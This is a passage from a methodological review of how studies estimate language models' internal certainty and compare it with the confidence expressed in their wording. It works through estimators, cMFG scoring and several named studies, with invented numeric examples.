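Averaging over pairs lowers the score by 0.135 even though the model is the same. Choices like this probably account for part of the 27-point difference between the two averages. How large that difference would be on identical answers with matching definitions cannot be determined from the published figures.

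Changing the prompt can also shift the level of a single estimator. Terranova and colleagues computed the probability of the option letter with two prompts. The first asked only for the letter, while the second also asked for a hedge and gave five examples. The mean ECE was 0.11 with the first prompt and 0.28 with the second. A study that measures internal certainty with one prompt and collects the model's wording with another may therefore be comparing different levels of certainty.

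### Do they order the answers in the same way?

Correlations between methods test agreement more directly than a comparison of AUROCs does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, computed these correlations for language models that graded students' work. They collected 14 grading questions in essay writing, science and mathematics teaching. Fourteen models graded each student answer five times, with three styles of prompt. From the five results, the researchers calculated 14 measures of uncertainty. Four used only the grades, and ten compared the accompanying explanations.

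The average Pearson correlations between measures were generally above 0.5. They were especially high among the four measures based on grades and among those that compared explanations in the same way. The pattern changed little between models, questions and prompts. But a correlation of 0.5 is only modest agreement, because a linear fit to one score accounts for just a quarter of the variation in the other.

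Even closely related measures can rank the same samples differently. The table shows three of the grade-based measures for two invented sets of five grades. In each column, a higher value means more uncertainty.

| Five grades | Share outside the majority | One minus the majority's lead over the second grade | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

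The share outside the majority is the same for both sets. The first set is more uncertain when measured by the majority's lead, because grade 2 has a larger share there, but the second is more uncertain when measured by entropy, because its grades are spread more widely.

Li and colleagues calculated all 14 measures from the same five gradings, which raises the correlations between them. If a model gave the same grade five times by chance, all four grade-based measures would show low uncertainty together. Measures calculated from separate sets of samples would probably agree less. All 14 measures are also based on sampling, so the benchmark doesn't show how well sampling agrees with token probabilities or probes.

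Indirect evidence suggests that agreement across those families can be poor. P(IK) had a sensitivity of zero in Xia and colleagues' tests because it is computed from the question alone. It gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score when the model offers both, while sequence probability usually gives them different scores. The two methods can still have similar AUROCs if both separate easy questions from hard ones well. Across models and methods, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity was only 0.26, so AUROC is a poor guide to whether an estimator responds to a change of answer.

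A method can also score the same fact differently when the wording changes. Mahaut and colleagues produced about eight paraphrases of each statement and applied the same probe to all of them. The probe's overall success hardly changed between sets of paraphrases. Scores for many individual facts were also stable, but for some the standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5. Overall success can stay stable because rises on some facts offset falls on others.

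Xia and colleagues found much more stable scores. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared scores only when the model's answer kept the same meaning. The average standard deviation was 0.11 or less for every method on SciQ and PopQA. But they never reworded the question, which makes this an easier test than paraphrasing the fact. The two results are compatible because scores can stay stable when the instruction changes and still vary with the wording of the fact.

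### Why do the methods differ?

The methods use different information. Sequence probability scores a single string, while agreement compares the meanings of answers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, and a trained correctness predictor learns from a labelled history of errors. The table shows the scores some of these methods would tend to give in four cases.

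| Case | Sequence probability | Agreement by meaning | Trained correctness predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with many common wordings | low | high | high if the model usually knows such facts |
| The same false answer, in the same words, every time | high | high | low if it has learned from similar errors |
| A firmly held right answer on a subject where the model often fails | high | high | low |
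| Several right answers, with the model choosing at random | low | low | high |

P(True) could be high in all four cases, since a model may rate as true both a false answer it always gives and any of several right ones. None of these scores is necessarily wrong, because how strongly a model favours an answer is different from whether that answer is right.

Xia and colleagues' results support this explanation. P(IK) and SAPLMA are both probes on the model's last layer, trained on labelled answers, but P(IK) reads the activations at the end of the question and SAPLMA reads them at the end of the answer. On SciQ, sensitivity was 0.00 for P(IK) and 0.21 for SAPLMA. The information available to a method can therefore matter even when the training is similar. In the same study, sequence probability became less sensitive after Platt scaling, partly because the scaling compresses the differences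 between scores.

The same measure may also work well on one model and poorly on another because the quality of the text it compares differs. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, entropy of the grades had the best average rank for predicting grading errors. But on essays and short answers from two public datasets, measures that compared explanations did better for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader, while grade-based measures did better for the least accurate model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's explanations, which were coherent enough to be informative.

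### What happens when a question has several right answers?

Ambiguous questions separate uncertainty about which answer to give from lack of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues define lack of knowledge as the distance between the model's distribution over answers, *p*, and a reference distribution, *p\**. Total uncertainty then has two parts:

−Σ *p\**(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) = −Σ *p\**(*y*) ln *p\**(*y*) + Σ *p\**(*y*) ln [*p\**(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

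The first term on the right is the entropy of the reference distribution, which reflects how many good answers the question has. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the model's lack of knowledge. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the reference and grows as the two differ more.

When a question has only one right answer, the entropy of the reference is zero and the divergence becomes −ln *p*(right answer). This explains why entropy usually works on such questions. If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, the divergence is at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the model's entropy is low, nearly all the probability is on one answer. That answer could be false, but a model that often did this with false answers would have a high average prediction error, so for an accurate model, low entropy usually means a small divergence.

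Neither argument holds when several answers are right. In one question, Tomov and colleagues ask for an essential component of the fire triangle. The reference probabilities are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The table compares two invented models on this question.

| Model | Heat | Fuel | Oxygen | Entropy | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0 |
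| Nearly always answers "heat" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.91 |

Entropy and the divergence rank the models in opposite orders. To test this on real models, the researchers built two sets of ambiguous questions, of 468 and 2,553 items. They estimated the reference distributions by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key words. They used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

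On the unambiguous TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91, and a measure of disagreement among three different models scored 0.85 to 0.87. On the ambiguous questions, all the types of estimator fell to nearly chance level, as did probes that the researchers had trained to use the model's activations to predict the divergence. The mathematical argument does not cover probes, so their failure is only an experimental result, and a different probe might do better.

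Under this study's strict definition of knowledge, a model that always answers "heat" lacks knowledge even though it is always right, because it does not reproduce how often each answer appears in text. The result shows that the estimators do not track distance from those frequencies. They may still indicate which answer a model favours, and an entropy of 0.11 describes the second model well for that purpose.

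### Where do the methods agree?

High AUROCs guarantee some agreement between estimators. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, sequence probability and P(True) have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, so they rank the wrong answer above the right one in about 15% and 14% of pairs that contain one of each. Both must therefore order at least 71% of these pairs correctly, a minimum reached when they never misorder the same pair. With two AUROCs of 0.65, the minimum falls to 30%. AUROC doesn't measure how estimators order two right answers or two wrong ones, so they can disagree completely on those pairs.

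The evidence that the methods agree is strongest for short factual questions with one right answer. Several kinds of estimator predict errors on TriviaQA much better than chance, so they tend to give low scores to many of the same wrong answers. Measures based on the same samples also tend to rise and fall together, as the grading benchmark shows.

The methods also agree on some comparisons between groups. Terranova and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size across their methods, and that models were better calibrated on average in English than in the other languages, though the difference from French was not statistically significant. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty in larger models with every method they tested on the Qwen and Llama families. Several estimators may therefore show that one model is more certain than another on a set of trivia questions, even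 when they give different scores to the same answer.

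## What have studies with a single measure of internal certainty concluded?

Most studies of the mismatch between expressed and internal certainty have used one estimator of internal certainty for each task, although different estimators can give the same answer very different scores. These studies usually conclude that a model's wording, or the confidence it states, is a poor guide to its internal certainty. How well the evidence supports this conclusion depends on the estimator, how the study measured expressed certainty, and the formula used to compare the two.

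### When the text never hedges

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real users' queries, after removing ambiguous questions. Gemini Ultra rated the decisiveness of each model's greedy answer. The researchers measured internal certainty as the share of 20 additional sampled answers that did not contradict the greedy one. A vague answer and a more specific one therefore count as agreeing. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" would agree on Barack Obama's birthplace.

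Averaging the faithfulness scores of all answers gives a misleading result when a model is usually certain. If the text always sounds completely sure, each answer's faithfulness equals its internal score. A model with an average internal certainty of 0.9 would then have an average faithfulness of 0.9, even though its wording never changes. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by internal certainty, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give the bins equal weight:

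cMFG = (1/10) Σ (mean faithfulness in bin *b*)

For text that always sounds sure, the ten averages rise from about 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, which gives a cMFG of 0.50. The researchers treat this score as the baseline.

With a plain prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged any answers, although even the highest average internal certainty on PopQA was only about 0.8. This is good evidence that the models' wording did not respond to their certainty. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the estimator, because text that never hedges would score about 0.5 under any estimator whose scores filled all ten bins. But the size of the overstatement does depend on the estimator, because for text that never hedges, the overstatement equals one minus the average internal score. The prompt may also have discouraged hedging, since it asked for a succinct answer of at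 most one sentence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended this design to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated decisiveness and judged whether each of 20 further answers was consistent with the first. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model judges whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination. These scores are more likely to reflect a scoring problem than extreme unfaithfulness. A score of 0.00 requires a gap of nearly 1 on every answer. If the first answer was worded firmly, almost all the further answers must have contradicted it, which is implausible for a yes/no question. The judging model was given each further answer and the claim but not the question, so it may have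 misinterpreted bare replies such as "No".

### When the prompt asks for hedges

Yona and colleagues also told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Gemini Ultra's cMFG on PopQA rose to 0.70, and GPT-4's rose to 0.63 when the prompt included examples of firm and hedged answers. No model scored above 0.59 on Natural Questions. The researchers concluded that models cannot faithfully convey their uncertainty in words and that prompting does little to fix this.

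A model can get a higher cMFG without putting its hedges in the right places. The table shows the cMFG that different ways of writing would get if internal certainty were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Decisiveness of the text | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.50 |
| Either 0 or 1, at random | 0.50 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal to internal certainty | 1.00 |

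A model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer would score 0.75, more than any model in the study, even though its wording would reveal nothing about its certainty. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness scores 0.5, which is true only if the level is always 0 or 1. Their plots of decisiveness against internal certainty support their conclusion better, because they show a weak correlation even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

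The study could make models look less faithful than they are because its scores left out questions that a model declined to answer. Models declined 1% of questions with the plain prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to hedge. If they declined mostly when they were uncertain, the scores excluded some of their most appropriate responses.

Noise in the decisiveness ratings may also have weakened the correlations. When Liu and colleagues applied the earlier study's rating method to 300 short answers, its ratings had a Pearson correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own method. Yona and colleagues had found general agreement with human ratings, but they compared average scores for each hedging phrase, which removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

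Liu and colleagues tried four short requests to express uncertainty. Even with the best prompt for each dataset, the models' average cMFG was only 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its certainty. The most successful kind of prompt describes the model as highly aware of how certain it is and gives examples of hedges. These system prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons.

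The preference result suggests that the new prompts produced more useful answers, but the cMFG scores do not show that the hedges followed internal certainty. The best score on PopQA was 0.75, which a model would also get by using the same moderate hedge in every answer. Liu and colleagues also report correlations between decisiveness and internal certainty, which could not be distinguished from zero for 14 of the 16 models. However, these correlations compare averages for each dataset and prompt, not individual answers, and they cover only the simpler prompts.

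### How *MetaFaith* chose its estimator

Liu and colleagues tried other estimators in preliminary tests but left them out of the main experiments because those estimators aligned poorly with the decisiveness of the text. Choosing an estimator this way favours a finding of faithfulness. Any remaining mismatch is therefore more convincing, but good agreement would be weak evidence.

An appendix gives cMFG scores on PopQA for several of the alternatives. The table shows some of these scores, for answers written without a request to hedge, next to the main study's scores for the same models and prompt.

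| Model | Sample agreement | Sequence probability | P(True) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

These differences don't necessarily mean that one estimator is better than another. If the text is always firm, cMFG can fall far below 0.5 only when few or no answers fall in the bins for high internal certainty. In that case, a score of 0.01 for P(True) means that the smallest Qwen model gave almost no probability to the reply that its answer was true. The prompt's format could easily have caused this, since P(True) is sensitive to how the researcher asks.

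The low scores for sequence probability are weak evidence of a mismatch. Liu and colleagues define this measure as 1 − *P*(*y* | *x*), which rises with uncertainty, and the formula alone doesn't show whether they reversed it before using it as a certainty score. If they didn't, a firm answer with a probability of 0.9 would have a gap of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

A change of estimator may also explain another of the study's conclusions, that methods for improving calibration can harm faithfulness. One method tested, SAR (shifting attention to relevance), estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. With SAR, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13. But SAR scores text the model has already written, so it cannot make the wording less faithful. The fall probably comes from replacing one internal score with another.

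Even the main measure differs from ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues report that they used beam search to get the further answers. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial answers at each step and, in its standard form, returns a list of different strings. Each string counts once, however probable it is. In the Canberra example, the four possible strings would be "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "Sydney" and another city. Two of the four name Canberra, so agreement would be 0.50, although the model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.65.

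### Stated confidence and option probabilities

Other studies compare a model's stated certainty with the probabilities it gives to listed options. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) used token probabilities as internal certainty and asked the model how certain it was. According to Liu and colleagues, the study covered several GPT models and two small open models, and used multiple-choice questions and a fixed set of confidence phrases. Multiple choice avoids splitting probability between wordings of the same answer. But a few fixed phrases cannot reflect small differences in certainty, and the results may not apply to the hedges a model uses in ordinary prose.

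Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in August 2026. On eight classification tasks, they measured internal certainty as the chosen option's share of the probability the model gave to all the options, and expressed certainty as a score from 0 to 10 that the model stated with its answer.

The two scores correlated more strongly across averages than across individual answers. The researchers first averaged both scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, and the Pearson correlation across these averages was 0.48. They then calculated the correlation across individual answers within each combination, and the mean of these correlations was 0.135. A linear fit with a correlation of 0.135 accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

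The higher figure comes largely from a difference between two groups of models. Instruction-tuned models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for base models, and they also stated higher confidence. This difference is enough to produce a positive correlation when the groups are pooled. Within the groups, the correlation between averages was 0.26 for base models and almost exactly zero for tuned models. The correlation across individual answers is the relevant figure for deciding whether to trust one answer more than another.

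The stated scores could still be related to internal certainty despite the weak correlation, because a relationship is hard to detect when most option probabilities are near 1 and most stated scores are between 8 and 10. Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where the stated scores were more spread out, but also larger gaps between the stated and internal scores. Instruction tuning was associated with a similar trade-off. The mean correlation was 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The average distance between the scores was 0.271 for tuned models and 0.241 for base models.

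The prompts also influenced the stated scores. They contained sample confidence scores, such as 5 and 6 for base models and 2 for tuned ones. The researchers chose these values after testing which gave a good balance of accuracy and correlation on three of the tasks. Two identical sample scores made the model's scores less varied, and very high sample scores pushed the model's scores towards the top of the scale. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the prompt.

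For TriviaQA and CoQA, two sets of questions with free-text answers, the internal measure was semantic entropy from five sampled answers, reversed so that higher values meant more certainty. Among ten tuned Llama and Mistral models, its correlation with stated confidence ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA. The base models' correlations were mostly lower, and on CoQA they were all close to zero or negative.

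The low figures for base models may come from the prompt, where each example answer had a random confidence score from 0 to 10. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so it could produce a random score too. With only five samples, noise in the entropy estimate would weaken the correlations further.

Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that it can preserve some information about which answers the model favours more strongly but should not be read as a calibrated probability. This is more cautious than claiming that models cannot express their uncertainty.

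The researchers call for tests with other internal measures and report a limited one in an appendix. For Qwen2.5-14B, stated confidence correlated positively with option probability in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. When the internal measure was the entropy of the options, the correlations were generally weaker and often negative. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlations for one prompt were 0.58 with option probability and −0.36 with reversed entropy.

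But the measure of expressed certainty also changed. For the entropy comparison, the researchers asked for the model's confidence in every option and averaged the scores. On a question with four options, a model that is certain might give 10 to one option and 0 to the others, which averages 2.5. A model with no idea might give 2.5 to every option, which produces the same average, or 5 to every option, which produces a higher one. Even a faithful model could therefore show a zero or negative correlation, so the appendix does not show that entropy and option probability lead to different conclusions.

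### A stated score as internal certainty

Ghafouri and colleagues (November 2024, revised June 2025) measured internal certainty by rescaling the uncertainty scores that GPT-4 gave with its verdicts on political statements. The statements came from LIAR, a dataset of 12,800 statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. To measure expressed certainty, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human ratings of assertiveness and used it to rate GPT-4's explanations.

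Ghafouri and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between internal certainty and assertiveness of 0.3 in their main analysis and 0.05 in an analysis of texts from a survey. They concluded that models often write highly assertive explanations despite low internal certainty. Two details of the analysis, besides the use of a stated score as the internal measure, could have produced a weak correlation even if the explanations were faithful.

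### Was the score certainty or the probability of truth?

The internal score may be the probability that the political statement is true, not the model's certainty in its own verdict. The two are very different when the model judges a statement false. For example, a model that gives a statement a 3% probability of being true is 97% certain that it is false.

Several details support this reading. In a caption, Ghafouri and colleagues describe certainty as "the predicted probability of an example being true". Their examples include certainty scores of 0.03 and 0.04, which would be strange for certainty in a true/false verdict, because a model that gave its verdict a 3% chance of being right should choose the opposite one. The explanation with a score of 0.04 also says that any politician who claims environmental policies hold back the economy is misinformed or misleading the public, which fits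 near-certainty that a claim is false. For hand labeling, the researchers mostly chose explanations with scores around 50 out of 100, where they thought the model was most likely to say it lacked information. This makes sense if 50 is the point of greatest uncertainty.

However, in the caption of another figure, they describe the score as the model's confidence in its own classification, which is evidence against this reading. They may have converted the probabilities before the main analysis without saying so.

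If *p* is the probability that a statement is true, certainty in the more probable verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 both give a certainty of 0.97. The table shows five invented statements from a perfectly faithful model, whose explanations are exactly as assertive as the model is certain.

| Statement | Probability that it is true | Certainty in the verdict | Assertiveness | Gap without folding |
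|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Assertiveness has a correlation of 1 with certainty in the verdict but 0 with the probability of truth. Without folding, a researcher would find no relationship and an average gap of 0.29. The model would appear to have written assertive explanations for statements A and B despite low certainty, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues report.

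Without folding, the correlation for a faithful model can also be positive or negative. Suppose the same model gives five other statements probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. It judges most of them true, and the Spearman correlation is 0.4. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, it judges most of them false, and the correlation is −0.4. If the scores were not folded, a correlation of 0.3 could therefore reflect the mix of true and false verdicts as much as the model's faithfulness.

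Ghafouri and colleagues show that their scores closely match how often statements are true, but this does not rule out the problem, because a calibrated probability of truth would match just as well. Their code and data are public, so one could settle the question by checking whether the analysis folds the scores and, if it does not, folding them and recalculating both correlations.

### Did the rewritten explanations weaken the correlation?

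The lower correlation of 0.05 was calculated across three versions of each explanation: GPT-4's original, and a less assertive and a more assertive version written by GPT-4o. The prompt for the more assertive version asked GPT-4o to write like a confident chief executive addressing a company. GPT-4's certainty about a statement presumably stayed the same across the three versions, so much of the variation in assertiveness came from the instructions to GPT-4o.

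Suppose GPT-4's certainty about three statements is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the original explanations have exactly these levels of assertiveness. Rewriting each explanation produces one version that is 0.3 less assertive and one that is 0.3 more assertive. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness is still 1 within each of the three versions, but only 0.32 across all nine texts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report the Spearman correlations for each version, which makes it possible to judge how much the rewriting matters.

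| Version of the explanation | Internal certainty and rated assertiveness | Rated assertiveness and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Less assertive | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Original | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| More assertive | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The correlation for the original explanations, 0.14, is higher than the pooled figure but still weak, so rewriting cannot be the only reason the pooled correlation is weak. The estimate is also imprecise. The reported p-value implies about 80 original explanations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.35. That range includes both no relationship and the 0.3 from the main analysis. If the internal scores were not folded, the problem would also affect the correlations for all three versions.

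### What the study establishes in either case

The evidence about assertiveness doesn't depend on the internal score. In the survey, 467 people in the United States gave 1,868 ratings of how assertive the explanations were. Across all versions, the fine-tuned model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the human ones. On a separate test set, the model's squared error was less than half that of earlier methods. These results are good evidence that a model can detect large differences in how assertive a text sounds.

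Rewriting the explanations could weaken the correlation with certainty, but it probably strengthened the agreement with people, because very hesitant and very firm texts are easy to tell apart. The agreement was 0.40 for the original explanations and close to zero for the less assertive ones. Individual ratings can also be badly wrong. The fine-tuned model gave an assertiveness of 0.0 to an explanation stating that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" he would negotiate down the national debt. Such errors would weaken any correlation with internal certainty.

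Survey respondents also rated the versions written to sound firmer as more assertive, although all three versions explained the same verdict. The writing instructions alone can therefore considerably change how sure an explanation sounds.

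## What happens to the conclusion when the measure is changed?

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues measured internal certainty in three ways for reasoning models, which write a long trace of intermediate steps before answering. They rated how decisive each step sounded and compared that rating with each estimate of the model's certainty about the step. The text and ratings stayed the same across the three comparisons, so only the measure of certainty changed.

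The study covers seven models and five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), HLE (expert questions from many fields), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (stories that require several steps of inference). Two of the models are ordinary instruction-tuned models included for comparison. Of the other five, only QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B (trained on the reasoning traces of a larger DeepSeek model) have results under all three estimators. Each of these two answered between 756 and 1,000 questions per dataset.

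### Three estimates for each step

The researchers split each trace into steps at blank lines, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step was on a scale from 0 to 1.

DeepConf, the logit-based estimator, uses the probabilities *P_i*(*j*) of the *k* most probable tokens at position *i*:

*C*(*i*) = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P_i*(*j*)

Gani and colleagues used the top five tokens, averaged *C* over the tokens in a step, divided the average by 8 and capped the result at 1. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other four have very small probabilities with large negative logarithms, so the score is high. The table gives the score for single positions in four invented cases.

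| Probabilities of the top five tokens | DeepConf score |
|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 0.20 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 each (1,000 equally likely tokens) | 0.86 |

A DeepConf score is therefore not a probability. A model that gives its chosen token a probability of 0.99 scores 0.65, while a model that gives 1,000 tokens equal probability scores higher. Such flat distributions are rare in ordinary text, so the score may still rank steps sensibly, but a score of 0.65 is not naturally comparable to a decisiveness of 0.65.

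Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. It compares the final-layer activations of the current step with those of the previous step and keeps only the links between tokens whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Averaging the token probabilities that pass through these links gives a local score *q_i*. RCC then mixes this with the score of the step before:

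*p*_1 = *q*_1, and *p_i* = 0.4 *q_i* + 0.6 *p*_(*i*−1)

Suppose three steps have local scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The third step's RCC score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the model worded that step with a decisiveness of 0.3, it would appear to understate its certainty by 0.36 under RCC, even though its decisiveness equals the local score.

The sampling-based estimator had to differ from the usual one because two traces for the same question rarely have corresponding steps. To score a step, the researchers gave the model the question and the earlier steps, then sampled 10 continuations of up to 200 tokens at a temperature of 0.8. A small Qwen model judged whether the step was consistent with each continuation, and the score is the share of continuations judged consistent. To limit computation, they scored at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last.

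This prefix-conditioned sampling measures how stable a step is given the text before it. If a doubtful choice early in the trace settles the answer, later steps can all score close to 1. In one MuSR story, a character moves a logbook, and the model must say where another character would look for it. QwQ-32B answered wrongly in three steps, with an average sampling score of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered correctly after 147 steps and averaged 0.535. QwQ's perfect score means that its three steps were stable given what came before them, but ten fresh attempts might still have ended with different answers.

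The method can also record a large mismatch when a model's doubt is stable. For example, if a model writes that it isn't sure whether an earlier court ruling applies, and all ten continuations are consistent with that, the step gets an internal score of 1 but has low decisiveness.

### The summary score

The faithfulness of a trace is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal certainty across its steps. To summarise a dataset, Gani and colleagues replaced cMFG, which gives equal weight to ten fixed bins of internal certainty, because reasoning traces often leave many of those bins empty. Their version, cMFG\*, sorts the traces by average internal certainty and divides them into bins with equal numbers of traces. It then weights each bin's mean faithfulness *f_j* by the width *w_j* of the range of certainty the bin covers:

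cMFG\* = Σ *w_j f_j* / Σ *w_j*

This solves the problem of empty bins but makes scores from different estimators hard to compare. Text that always sounds completely sure now gets the midpoint of the estimator's range instead of about 0.50. That midpoint is 0.80 if internal scores run from 0.6 to 1.0, and 0.60 if they run from 0.2 to 1.0. An estimator with a narrow range of high scores can therefore make the same text look more faithful.

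Noise also lowers the sampling result, because using ten continuations produces a gap even when the wording is perfectly faithful. The lowest cMFG\* occurring under sampling is therefore weak evidence that the models are less faithful to that kind of certainty. Comparing models under a single estimator is safer, but these problems can still affect the result.

### Does decisive wording go with high certainty?

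The conclusion depends heavily on the estimator. Gani and colleagues averaged Spearman correlations between decisiveness and internal certainty over models, datasets and prompts. For whole traces, the correlation was 0.631 under DeepConf but only 0.104 under sampling. A researcher who used only DeepConf could reasonably report that reasoning models sound more decisive when they are internally more certain, while one who used only sampling would report almost no relationship. For single steps, the correlations were 0.445 under DeepConf, 0.210 under RCC and 0.163 under sampling.

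Noise in the ten continuations probably doesn't explain the figure of 0.104, because averaging over up to 20 steps removes most of that noise. The choice of steps may matter more, since a long trace can have well over 100 steps. The researchers tested this by scoring up to 100 steps per trace and repeatedly picking 20 of those steps. The dataset averages barely changed, but a correlation depends on the scores of individual traces, which could have changed more.

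The high correlation for DeepConf may have little to do with faithfulness. Hesitant phrases may be harder to predict, token by token, than the routine wording of a calculation. DeepConf would then fall wherever the text hedges, even if the hedge was unrelated to the model's certainty about the claim. Gani and colleagues attribute the result to DeepConf's closeness to the surface form of the text. DeepConf may therefore be the estimator least able to detect misplaced hedges.

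### Which model is more faithful?

The table shows the averages over the five datasets with the baseline prompt, which contained no request to express uncertainty. Average decisiveness was 0.717 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.628 for QwQ-32B.

| Estimator | DeepSeek: internal certainty | QwQ: internal certainty | DeepSeek: cMFG\* | QwQ: cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
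| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Sampling | 0.682 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek is more faithful under RCC and DeepConf, and QwQ is more faithful under sampling. The differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error, but they are consistent across the 15 combinations of dataset and prompt. DeepSeek scored higher in all 15 under RCC and 14 under DeepConf, but in only two under sampling, with one tie, so a single odd dataset is unlikely to explain the reversal.

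The choice of estimator also changes which model appears more certain. Gani and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's higher faithfulness partly to QwQ's tendency to have greater internal confidence and use less decisive wording. The RCC results fit this explanation, but under DeepConf QwQ was less certain than DeepSeek.

The reversal also depends on the formula. Comparing only each model's average decisiveness with its average internal certainty would not produce a reversal, because DeepSeek's two averages are closer together than QwQ's under all three estimators. Under sampling, the difference is 0.035 for DeepSeek and 0.132 for QwQ. cMFG\* gives a different result because it measures the gap at each step, so overstatements and understatements don't cancel, and then reweights the traces.

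The choice of estimator also changes where confident errors appear. For each estimator, the researchers picked out the wrong answers in the top quarter of internal certainty. Under DeepConf, a large share of AIME's wrong answers fell in that group, whereas LegalBench stood out under sampling. A developer looking for the subject in which a model is most often confidently wrong would check a different one first depending on the estimator.

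### Do the models overstate or understate their certainty?

Most of the single-measure studies describe text that sounds too sure. In these reasoning traces, however, understatement was more common than overstatement under RCC and DeepConf, and the two were almost equally common under sampling.

| Estimator | Text more certain than the model | Text less certain than the model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
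| RCC | 26.9% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| DeepConf | 31.2% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| Sampling | 44.7% | 46.4% | 8.9% |

These percentages count examples, so a tiny gap counts the same as a large one. They also pool different models. Under sampling, DeepSeek's text expressed more certainty on average than its internal score indicated, and QwQ's expressed less, so the even split may well hide opposite tendencies. The direction can also change with the measure for a single model and dataset. On AIME, DeepSeek's average decisiveness was 0.834, which overstates its certainty by 0.071 under RCC and 0.100 under sampling, but understates it by 0.075 under DeepConf.

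The DeepConf figures depend on the divisor of 8, which the researchers chose to suit the range of scores in preliminary experiments. If we ignore the steps that reached the cap, a divisor of 10 would lower QwQ's average certainty from 0.694 to 0.555. QwQ's text would then overstate its certainty by 0.073 on average instead of understating it by 0.066. The divisor has almost no effect on the correlation of 0.631, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

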